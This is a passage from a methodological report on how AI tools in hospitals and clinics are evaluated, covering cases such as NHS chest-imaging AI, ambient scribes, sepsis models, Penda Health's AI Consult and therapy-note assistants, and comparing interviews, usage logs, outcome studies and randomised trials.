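In the pilots, staff accepted both tools, but only ChatAI had a measured time saving. A manager who saw only those results would have had no reason to prefer the Brussels assistant.

Some of what later mattered could have been learned before ChatAI's launch. Someone could have asked who would keep each department's content current and what that person would get out of it, which systems the IT department planned to replace, and what the outside agency would require for each upload. Yeow and colleagues recommend putting those last two questions to the IT department and the agency, and asking takes little effort. In Brussels the assistant reads notes and test results that staff must record anyway, so it depends less on volunteers.

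The evidence doesn't show that building a tool into the patient record caused the different outcomes, because the two hospitals also differed in country, type of software, licensing, the breadth of the pilot and the delay before launch. With only one outcome from each hospital, any of these differences, alone or together, could be the explanation.

The outcomes are not comparable either. ChatAI lost its rosters about seven months after launch. If Yeow and colleagues had stopped at five months, as the Brussels study did, they would have described a chatbot that still had its most popular content and an innovation centre working hard to recruit users. The Brussels assistant may do well for years, but its hospital will also replace systems and change rules, and nobody had tested the assistant under such changes when the study ended.

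Suppliers describe the same problem. *Beyond the pilot phase* (Patil and Stavropoulou, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people at 11 AI companies that had received public money for pilots in England's National Health Service (NHS). The interviewees complained that the companies and the funding schemes had expected different things, that adoption had little national coordination, and that the evaluations did not produce the evidence other hospitals wanted before buying. These people had products to sell, so they were unlikely to say that a pilot had ended because the product was poor. Their last complaint still fits the two cases here, since neither pilot was designed to find out whether the tool would last.

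### Choosing hospitals to test an explanation

Studying two or more hospitals can support a firmer answer if researchers choose the sites to test an explanation. Under replication logic, a principle associated with the methodologist Robert Yin, each site is a separate test. The researchers first write down the explanation and what it predicts. They then choose some sites where it predicts the same outcome, which Yin calls literal replication, and others where it predicts a different outcome for a stated reason, which he calls theoretical replication.

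Suppose the explanation is that a tool fades when staff must feed it data as an extra chore. ChatAI and the Brussels assistant both fit, but they suggested the explanation, so they can't also test it. A researcher could follow four more hospitals for two years:

- two where departments upload content by hand, and where the explanation predicts that use will fall
- two where the tool reads existing records, and where it predicts that use will hold up

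One of the hospitals with manual uploads should also give all staff access to the tool, since a shortage of licences could otherwise explain a fall in use equally well. If the tool there is still heavily used after two years, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. If use falls there but holds up where the tool reads existing records, that supports the explanation.

Researchers who use replication logic test a prediction at each hospital, and they choose the number of sites according to how many rival explanations they want to rule out. They are not estimating what share of AI tools fail, and four hospitals would be far too small a sample for that. The prediction is usually the weak point. "Use will depend on local context" fits any result, and researchers who settle on a prediction after the interviews can adjust it to match nearly any set of hospitals.

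Yeow and colleagues suggest that they found nothing under culture because the whole hospital may have shared one culture. If so, interviewing more people there would not have helped, which is a good reason to compare sites. They propose studying two or more institutions with the same framework to see whether an effect appears.

### AI for chest scans in England

The largest multi-site study of this kind follows an NHS programme that gave 12 regional imaging networks £21 million to buy AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied ten of the networks between March and September 2024. They held 51 interviews with network teams, trust staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities,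 and read 166 documents. They also looked closely at two trusts in each of three networks.

The programme ran late almost everywhere. The networks were supposed to sign contracts by November 2023, but the three that the team studied in depth signed in March, May and September 2024. Staff were supposed to start using the tools in December 2023, but the first sites started in May 2024. The tools were running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

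Much of the delay came before installation. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Every network then had to answer queries from losing bidders, some of which alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks could choose a supplier but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks, one trust led the contracting for the rest, and in others each trust signed its own.

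Each trust then had to connect the tool to its own imaging systems and get it through its own safety and data-protection checks. The checks differed so much that many trusts would not or could not process another trust's paperwork. Some committees met rarely, so a form could wait weeks for a signature. At one trust, the clinical safety officer sped up the approval by joining a longer project meeting to go through the risk documents.

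A study of one trust could have found any of these problems, but it could not easily have ruled out that trust's managers or supplier as the cause. Similar delays in networks with different staff and tools make a local explanation much less plausible. The comparison also showed that shared IT systems had mixed effects. One network had already moved its trusts onto standard systems, so it did not have to repeat the installation work in each trust. Another used the programme to bring its trusts onto a common platform, and the size of that job delayed the AI tools. Shared systems seem to help hospitals that already have them, but building them while introducing AI can slow the work down.

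For *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) chose sites that differed in scan type, supplier, region and stage of progress. Sampling for variety is a weaker test than replication logic, because the researchers did not predict what would happen at each site. For example, interviewees said that a dedicated project manager made an important difference. To test this, researchers would need to choose otherwise similar networks with and without one before knowing which were late.

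The sample was also missing two networks, one because it had joined the programme late and the other because it was having severe trouble introducing the tools. Their absence probably matters, because the second network could have shown what makes a deployment go badly.

### Results from 2026

Because of the delays, the first phase could not study the tools in daily use. A second phase did, and Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, gives its main results. The software ranked X-rays by how suspicious they looked and moved the worrying ones up the queue for a human reader. Where the team could measure it, about 90% of the images with a high suspicion of cancer got priority. Those images were more likely than less urgent ones to have results within 24 hours.

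The number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others. The evaluators could not say why, but they suggest differences in backlogs, staffing and precautions against AI errors. Results were better in trusts without a major shortage of CT capacity, which makes sense because a patient whose X-ray is read sooner may then wait longer for a CT scan. The evaluators found this explanation by comparing trusts, and it would be worth testing in other hospitals chosen for having plenty of scanner time or very little.

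In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) followed one chest X-ray tool at five sites and held 34 staff interviews, 11 before the tool arrived and 23 after. Staff generally thought its sorting of urgent images worked, but how useful they found it depended on the local workload. Because every site used the same tool, this difference is easier to attribute to the departments. The interviews accompanied a randomised trial, and each site's lead researcher invited the interviewees, so the sample may underrepresent people who wanted nothing to do with the tool.

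The evaluators also found that overall costs were lower with AI than in the period just before it, with a negligible health gain. They add that the records of implementation costs had notable gaps. Staff often took on project management on top of their normal jobs, or left those jobs to do it, and where a trust did not log those hours, the tool will have looked cheaper than it was. Many trusts were also poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects, so the measured results come disproportionately from trusts with good data, which may be better run in other ways.

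By July 2026, AI was in everyday use across 64 trusts and supporting one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which introduces a podcast made with the consultancy KPMG and featuring an NHS England official. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports that the government has promised another £20 million to reach every trust by 2029. A study that ended in November 2024 would have described a programme that had reached barely a third of its trusts. These figures show that the delays did not end the programme, but not whether patients did better.

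### One risk calculator over five years

Clinicians' opinions of a tool can also change over time, and researchers need to interview them repeatedly to see the change. In *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives*, Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby did so for a calculator that estimates how long a patient with advanced heart failure would survive with and without an implanted heart pump. Between 2020 and 2024 they held 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators at six US heart centres. The interviews took place about once a year while the tool was being designed and about once a quarter after clinics began using it.

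Many physicians doubted the calculator at first. Some thought the data behind it too sparse or out of date, and one wanted to see it validated several times. A validation study published in 2022 did not resolve these doubts. The researchers observed that physicians became willing to use the calculator after respected colleagues endorsed it at conferences, and still more confident after using it themselves. After several months of use, most said its predictions were accurate.

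That last opinion can't be based on outcomes, because the calculator predicts survival at one and two years, and a physician who has used it for a few months has not yet seen whether the predictions came true. The physicians probably meant that the numbers matched their own expectations for each patient. The finding is good evidence of how trust grew and of the order in which publication, endorsement and experience affected it.

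The repeated interviews also showed that most physicians had wanted to give patients the results themselves, but many eventually passed the task to nurse coordinators, who had more time. At most sites this took the coordinators only a few minutes, because they already used an earlier decision aid from the same research group to teach patients about the pump. At one site the coordinator declined because they felt that explaining survival estimates was outside their role, and use of the tool stopped there. Researchers probably could not have predicted this from an interview with that site's physician before the launch, and an average across the six sites would have hidden it.

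The participants were mostly allies of the project. The physicians championed it, the nurse coordinators were paid members of an advisory panel, and two of the three researchers belonged to the group that had developed the decision support system. Trust may therefore have grown more, and more smoothly, than it would at a hospital that simply bought the calculator. These ties also make the refusal more credible, because neither the researchers nor the coordinator had an interest in reporting it.

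### What extra sites and years cost

Studying more sites usually means interviewing fewer people at each. Of the 51 interviews in the first NHS phase, 17 were with staff at the six trusts, and two of those trusts had one interview each. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues had asked for people with direct experience of buying and preparing the tools, and they acknowledge that they may have missed colleagues who had a less favourable view of the programme. One person can reliably report that a committee took two months to meet, but is a poor guide to what forty radiographers think. The observations and documents help much more with establishing events than with establishing staff opinion.

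Participants often drop out of long studies. In the heart-pump study, some clinicians left their jobs and the researchers replaced them with newcomers. Dexter and colleagues held just over two interviews per clinician on average, so a change in who was interviewed could explain some of the shift between rounds, as in the Brisbane radiology study. Analysing only the people who stayed would not fully solve this, because they may be the ones who like the work and its tools.

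The tool changes as well. The heart-pump calculator at first showed patients their chance of dying. The cardiologists asked for the chance of survival instead, with the figure without the pump placed first so that patients could see the improvement. Some thought doctors elsewhere gave patients too gloomy a view of the pump, and the researchers worried about keeping the display balanced. Clinicians who praised the calculator in 2024 had helped design its display.

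For most of the Brussels pilot, the assistant could search only the hospital's own clinical documents. The researchers switched on the complete system in the last week, so the 64% daily use figure mostly describes a simpler product than the one 1,028 people later used. Long studies need a dated record of each version, or readers can't tell whether opinions changed because people got used to the tool or because the tool got better.

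Sometimes a hospital loses access to a tool. During the second NHS phase, one supplier went bankrupt, and the hospital trust that used its software had to stop using it. Nobody had planned to study that, and asking staff about workflow and their trust in the software, or checking its sensitivity, would not have warned a hospital that it would happen.

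## Usage logs, outcome studies and randomised trials

Researchers can often check clinicians' claims that a tool saves them time, because electronic record systems log when someone opens a message, starts a note and signs it. These logs cover every user, including people who would never agree to an interview, but they don't record users' reasons. Outcome studies and randomised trials compare results such as errors, burnout or patients' health with and without the tool.

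### Drafted replies to patients

In July and August 2023, Stanford Health Care gave 162 clinicians a language model that drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and on average they used 20% of the drafts. Their replies took about 12 seconds longer than in the five weeks before the pilot, a difference that could be due to chance. But their ratings of their own workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of their exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4.

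Only 73 of the 162 completed the questionnaires both before and after the pilot, while the logs covered nearly everyone who answered messages, so the two results come partly from different people. There was also no comparison group, so a quieter month could explain some of the relief. The gastroenterology staff reported a larger fall in workload than the primary care staff, but among gastroenterology doctors the tool had more critics than promoters, which suggests the drafts may not be the only cause of the fall. Clinicians expected the drafts to save time before the pilot and still thought so afterwards, although the logs showed no saving.

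A larger study at NYU Langone Health suggests that the low use was not limited to a short pilot. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. When the system showed a draft, clinicians started from it 19.4% of the time. Median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch, but time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out this saving.

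If the medians are treated as averages, using a draft saves roughly 24 seconds on one message in five, or just under five seconds per message that comes with a draft. That saving would disappear if clinicians spent only six seconds looking at each draft they rejected. Even the 24 seconds may not be due to the drafts, because clinicians may have used them mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway.

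The NYU researchers could measure which drafts people preferred. Clinicians were more likely to use short, readable and informative ones, and doctors leaned towards neutral wording while support staff were more receptive to warmth. The researchers could only suggest explanations for the general reluctance to use drafts, such as a poor fit with the workflow and the effort of reviewing a constant stream of text. An interviewer could test these explanations by asking a clinician about the last ten drafts they rejected.

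### How much time AI scribes seem to save

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes one medical group's pilot of AI scribes, or note-writing assistants. Most clinicians reported saving hours a week on record-keeping outside clinic hours, while the logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week. These figures measure somewhat different things, but the true gap between reported and logged savings may be wider. The survey included all participants, whereas the log analysis covered only the high users, who were 45 of the 79 clinicians and probably saved the most.

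Clinicians' impressions sometimes match the logs. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, their comments about saving time agreed with the record system's timings. One doctor estimated saving 15 minutes a day and another about two hours a week, while a third had saved far less than expected. Clinicians may therefore be fairly reliable about whether they save time but less reliable about how much.

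Burnout is harder to check because there is no log of it. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. This is a large fall, but the study compared clinicians with their own earlier answers. People often feel hopeful about a new tool, and some who were having an unusually bad month at the start would have felt better a month later anyway. A randomised trial deals with the second problem because its comparison group will also include people having a bad month.

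### Two randomised trials of scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual.

The Wisconsin trial tested a scribe from the company Abridge. All 66 practitioners eventually got the tool, at randomly assigned times. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe three groups that switched over at six-week intervals, an arrangement called a stepped-wedge design. It lets researchers compare people who have the tool with people still waiting for it, and each person with their own earlier work. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively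 reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, gives the main results with their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Change compared with usual practice | DAX (UCLA) | Nabla (UCLA) | Abridge (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −0.36 hours a day (−0.55 to −0.17) |
| Exhaustion or burnout score | −0.32 on a 0–4 scale (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.44 on a 1–5 scale (−0.62 to −0.25) |
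| Broader well-being score | +2.83 on a 10–50 scale (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 on a 10–50 scale (+1.14 to +4.23) | +0.14 on a 1–5 scale (+0.004 to +0.28) |

The Wisconsin burnout scores must be on the 1–5 scale that Afshar and Baumann describe, because the practitioners' average at the start was 2.49. Xi gives the scale as 10 to 50, on which a fall of 0.44 would be negligible. The rise in professional fulfilment, the well-being score used in Wisconsin, did not count as statistically significant because the researchers had split the usual 5% allowance for false positives between two main outcomes.

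The UCLA results show that physicians can feel better without saving time. DAX users spent about as long on notes as the comparison group, but their well-being scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla users. Perhaps it is a relief not to type while a patient is talking, even if the note takes just as long to finish. Or physicians may have answered the questionnaires more positively because they had been given a new tool. Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so randomisation doesn't remove this second effect. The UCLA researchers also treat the well-being results as secondary findings that need confirmation in larger trials.

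UCLA physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, so the time figures average over many visits without the scribe. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, the saving in those visits would be about a third. That assumption may be wrong, but the calculation shows how a tool that helps a great deal in some visits can have a modest average effect in a trial. The usage figures don't show why physicians left the scribe off in about two visits out of three. They might have worried about accuracy, disliked asking patients for permission, or seen patients whose notes took only a minute.

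Afshar and Baumann also interviewed ten of the Wisconsin participants after the trial, so their accounts can be compared with the logs. The interviewees described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe. In the logs, the fall in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, which were artefacts of how they had standardised the data. The estimated saving was then 0.19 hours a day, with an interval from zero to 0.38 hours. A saving of ten or twenty minutes a day is still plausible, but the logs don't show that after-hours work became rare for participants in general.

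The ten interviewees used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits, so they may have had less evening work than their colleagues. They may also have been thinking only of notes, while the logs also included other work in the record, such as answering messages. Their comments are better evidence that they could pay more attention to patients and felt less mental strain, neither of which time logs measure.

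Even the Wisconsin trial does not represent all clinicians. Its participants had to be willing to use the scribe, own an Apple device and see at least 20 patients a week. After the trial the hospital extended the scribe to 556 clinicians, who used it for 64.2% of the notes where it was applicable, so demand extended beyond the trial's 66 participants.

### A larger study in 2026

In April 2026, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe. Clinicians at four of the centres chose whether to have a scribe, so the study was not a randomised trial. The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. This removes the effect of stable differences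 between the two groups, but if adopters also tried to become more efficient in other ways at the same time, the analysis would not separate that effect from the scribe's.

For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record as a whole (9.1 to 17.7). They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant, although some alternative analyses found a significant fall. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on patients' messages and test results.

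The estimates of time saved on notes are fairly close, even though the studies defined a day differently and used several products. The pilot's high users saved 13.6 minutes a day, the adopters in the five-centre study saved 16, and the Wisconsin participants saved about 20 after the researchers excluded outliers. These savings are well short of the hours a week that many clinicians in the pilot reported.

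Savings still varied widely around the average. Adopters who used the scribe for at least half their notes saved 27.3 minutes on documentation, while the rest saved 9.8. Only 577 of the 1,809 adopters were known to be such heavy users. Interviewers who recruit enthusiasts will hear mainly from this group, whose members could honestly report savings nearly three times those of other users. Heavy use may not have caused the larger saving, since clinicians whose visits suit the tool have more reason to keep using it.

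Use can be even more concentrated than that. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes an academic emergency department where doctors used an AI scribe in 11.2% of 8,740 eligible visits, and the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe. The doctors used it mostly for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter. Documentation took 28% less time with the scribe, but this may be partly because those visits were easier. In another emergency department in the review, clinicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Whether an AI scribe saves a hospital time can therefore depend on whether it replaces typing or a human scribe.

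Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout, so their study cannot show whether the relief found in the smaller trials would also occur among thousands of clinicians. Usage logs cover everyone only if suppliers record and share them. Some suppliers could not provide data on how intensively clinicians used their scribes, so the study lacked it for 452 adopters.

### Two sepsis models

The accuracy of a sepsis model can change when it moves to another hospital, much as staff's opinions of a tool can. Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, offered customers a model that predicted sepsis. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test on patients from somewhere other than where the developer built the model, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a higher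 score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

At the alert threshold researchers examined, the model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Nurses and doctors could have told an interviewer about the false alarms, but probably not about the two-thirds of sepsis patients the model missed. To count those, researchers had to check the records of patients the model had not flagged.

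The Michigan result also came from one hospital, so it didn't show how the model performed elsewhere. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The result did show that a hospital could not assume the developer's figure applied to its own patients. Epic later revised the model and encouraged hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

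Johns Hopkins researchers studied their own sepsis alert system, TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), using both patient outcomes and interviews with clinicians. Their 2022 outcome study included 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients. In a separate study, clinicians who used TREWS told interviewers that they saw it as a partner that left decisions to them. They had come to trust it through experience and expert endorsement, without needing to know how machine learning works.

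The interviews help explain why a clinician might respond to an alert, and the outcome study shows that patients did better when someone responded. Neither establishes that the alerts saved lives. Clinicians may have responded faster on calmer shifts, or to patients whose illness was easier to recognise, and those patients might have done better even without the software. A senior researcher on both studies also had a commercial interest, having founded a company that sells the system. To isolate the effect of the alerts, the researchers would have had to randomly assign them to clinicians or wards.

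### Three kinds of evidence from Penda Health

Researchers have studied one AI tool, AI Consult, through interviews, an outcome study and a randomised trial at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to read what the officer has typed into the patient's record and comment on the diagnosis and treatment.

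| Study | Version and period | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-methods study | On request, February to October 2024 | Logs of 258,106 visits; interviews and groups with 42 staff | Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits |
| Outcome study | Automatic, January to April 2025 | Doctors' ratings of 5,666 visits | Fewer errors |
| Randomised trial | Automatic, April to July 2025 | 9,347 patients followed for 14 days | No significant difference in treatment failure |

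In the first version of the tool, clinical officers had to press a button and choose the kind of advice they wanted. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, used logs from all 16 clinics to see how often officers did this. Of the requests, 61% were for the short summary. The researchers then chose eight clinics with a mix of high and low patient numbers and high and low use of the tool, and randomly selected 42 staff from them, including 26 clinical officers.

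The logs showed that officers still skipped the tool in more than half of visits in September 2024, after eight months. In interviews, some officers said they used it only for complex or ambiguous patients, or to confirm a decision they had already made. Others complained that the internet was unreliable, or that the tool recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya. It had also classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that a tool that works only when clinicians consult it will miss patients whom they wrongly believe they can manage alone. The interviews could not establish how often officers who felt confident were wrong to skip the tool.

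Choosing clinics with high and low use is a good way to find out why use varies. But the published themes combine the answers from all eight clinics, so readers cannot tell whether the low-use clinics had worse internet, more experienced officers or less enthusiastic managers.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. It checked each part of the record as the officer finished it and showed a green tick, a yellow bell, or a red warning that the officer had to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had this version with colleagues who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The assignment within each clinic was equivalent to randomisation.

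In the first weeks, officers who could see the warnings left between 35% and 40% of visits with an unresolved red warning, about the same as colleagues for whom the software ran silently in the background. The logs could not show whether an officer had disagreed with a warning or never read it. Penda's staff therefore shadowed officers at every clinic and saw that the system was slow, so advice often arrived too late to be useful. While coaching officers, they also found that some typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

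Penda speeded up the software, coached the officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved warnings in the AI group then fell to 20%, while the other group stayed at 40%. In the first month, officers with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it (interval from 3.0% more to 11.1% fewer). In the following seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9% to 24.2%). Observation thus helped turn a tool that staff largely ignored into one with a measurable effect. The faster software, coaching and practice overlapped, so the study could not measure how much each contributed to the improvement.

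Independent doctors judged these errors from the written record alone. The tool encouraged longer notes, so some visits may have looked better because the officer wrote more down. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. All 36 officers who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care, but 21 others with access to it did not reply. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

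The patients reported no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reactions were also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicine from an officer were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medicine, probably because they had got what they came for.

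### The Penda trial

Four days after the outcome study ended, researchers began enrolling patients in a formal trial at all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

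The raw percentages slightly favour the officers without AI, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08) favours those with it. An odds ratio below 1 means failure was less likely with the tool. The two results can differ in direction because the groups saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. In the following invented example, patients do better with AI at both clinics but worse overall, because the AI group sees most of its patients at the clinic with more failures.

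| Invented data | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it is still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

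The effect may also have differed between clinics, which the trial's average doesn't show. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each clinic had too few failures for a reliable result. The average would be of little help to a manager deciding where to invest in better internet or more coaching, who would learn more from visiting the clinics.

Expert reviewers again rated the notes of officers with AI more highly. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the officers' decisions justified in 28.4%. These figures are direct evidence of how much officers relied on the tool, and they suggest that many ignored good advice, although the trial did not record their reasons. Unlike the outcome study, the trial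 added no incentives to use the tool, so it was closer to what a clinic could expect from installing the software without promoting it.

One clinician credited the first version of AI Consult with improving patients' satisfaction, and the clinics' scores did rise during that period. In the trial, satisfaction was the same with and without the newer version, so something else may have caused the earlier rise. Staff also disagreed about whether the tool lengthened consultations. The outcome study found a median of 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may have timed different parts of the visit, and officers may have become quicker with practice.

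The officers in the comparison group had probably seen the tool's advice before. Many would have worked at Penda in 2024, when the first version was available, and Korom and colleagues found that officers learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. If the comparison group had kept some of that learning, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect in a clinic that had never used it.

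The trial tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment. Much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared in the summer of 2026. A newer model might give better advice, but it would have to be much better to make up for officers who don't follow the advice they already get. With scribes, the software can change during the trial itself. Afshar and Baumann warn that the supplier can do this without notice, so the scribe in week 15 may not be the one that clinicians used in week 2. Their hospital checks its usage data every two weeks for sudden shifts.

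Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that a Penda clinical officer named Njeri had heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and that a specialist had confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her and said she would have missed it on any other day. The case shows how the tool might help, but the only evidence of what would have happened without it is Njeri's own judgement. The trial could easily have missed such a benefit, because a child sent home with an undetected heart defect may seem well 14 days later. Researchers would have to follow patients for much longer to find out how often the tool leads to such discoveries and how often it sends healthy children to a specialist.

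## Three studies of one pilot: AI-written therapy notes at KidsAbility

The three studies at Penda covered two versions of one tool, so their results could differ because the software had changed. At KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in southwestern Ontario, three teams studied the same 2024 pilot, in which ten occupational therapists tried two language-model tools that turned their rough session notes into finished ones.

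Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed staff and concluded that the tools fitted the work badly. Amenyo, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality*, had four clinicians score notes without telling them who or what wrote each one, and concluded that the AI-assisted notes were about as good as human-written ones. DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues (2026), who had built one of the tools, concluded in *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* that it improved the notes but did not clearly save time.

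The pilot's original purpose was to save time. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that supported the project, describes therapists spending up to two minutes on reports and notes for every minute with a client. KidsAbility hoped to use the time saved to treat more children and shorten its waiting lists.

### From a rough note to a finished one

Occupational therapists help children manage everyday activities such as drinking from a cup. After each session they write a progress note, usually in the SOAP format, whose four parts are subjective (what the child, family or teachers report), objective (what the therapist observed), assessment (the therapist's interpretation) and plan (what happens next). Many therapists first jot down a scratch note of a few bullet points to jog their memory, then write the full note later.

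Amenyo and colleagues reproduce an example in which a pupil could drink from a cup at home but had difficulty at school. The therapist's scratch note ended with a plan to visit again in the summer. Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, turned the note into full sentences under the four headings. It put the parent's report about a new cup under "objective", although the therapist had only heard about the cup. It also added that the summer visit would help the therapist understand the differences between home and school, which is a sensible reason for a visit but was not in the therapist's note.

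In the pilot, the ten therapists used Copilot for three weeks. After a week's break, they used a custom model called KAUWbot for another three. DiMaio and colleagues had made KAUWbot by fine-tuning (further training) Llama 3 8B, a small openly available language model, on KidsAbility's past notes. With its own model, the centre did not have to send health information to an AI company. Therapists had to review and edit every draft from either tool, and they remained legally responsible for the result.

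The developers needed pairs of scratch notes and finished notes to train the custom model, but therapists don't usually save their scratch notes. So the developers had a larger model write artificial scratch notes from the finished ones, with 45 real pairs as examples. The artificial notes were clearer and better structured than therapists' usual ones, so the custom model learned from tidier input than it would get in the pilot.

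### What the therapists told interviewers

Kupferschmidt and colleagues held 30 interviews, each lasting 20 to 35 minutes, with 20 clinicians. Ten took part in the pilot and gave interviews before and after it. The other ten had not used the tools in the pilot and gave one interview each. In the abstract, the researchers describe all 20 as pilot participants, so someone who read only the abstract would think twice as many people had tried the tools. They also describe the custom model as trained with two techniques that DiMaio and colleagues tried and rejected. This error matters less because it doesn't affect what therapists said about the drafts.

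The researchers grouped what they heard into four themes:

- Therapists document their work in very different ways.
- The burden of documentation comes from the whole system of paperwork, and no single type of note is responsible for it.
- Therapists need flexible tools and the freedom to decide when to use them.
- Therapists and AI systems each have to learn how to work with the other.

The first theme explains why the tool suited some therapists better than others. Those who saw children at the centre could write fairly detailed scratch notes during a session or just after it. Those in schools moved between classrooms full of children and wrote little or nothing until later. One described keeping a running tally of tasks in their head and starting the paperwork in the early afternoon. Because the tool starts from a scratch note, it has much less input in schools, where about half of KidsAbility's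 clients receive therapy.

Under the second theme, one therapist who had used the tools said, "I don't think it's our ability to write", and blamed the number of tasks staff had. Another complained that a pre-assessment form, a SOAP note and a consent form all documented the same interaction. The centre had recently moved to a new electronic record, which many found clunky. Several therapists valued their SOAP notes, and one who saw about 60 families relied on them to remember what had happened with each child.

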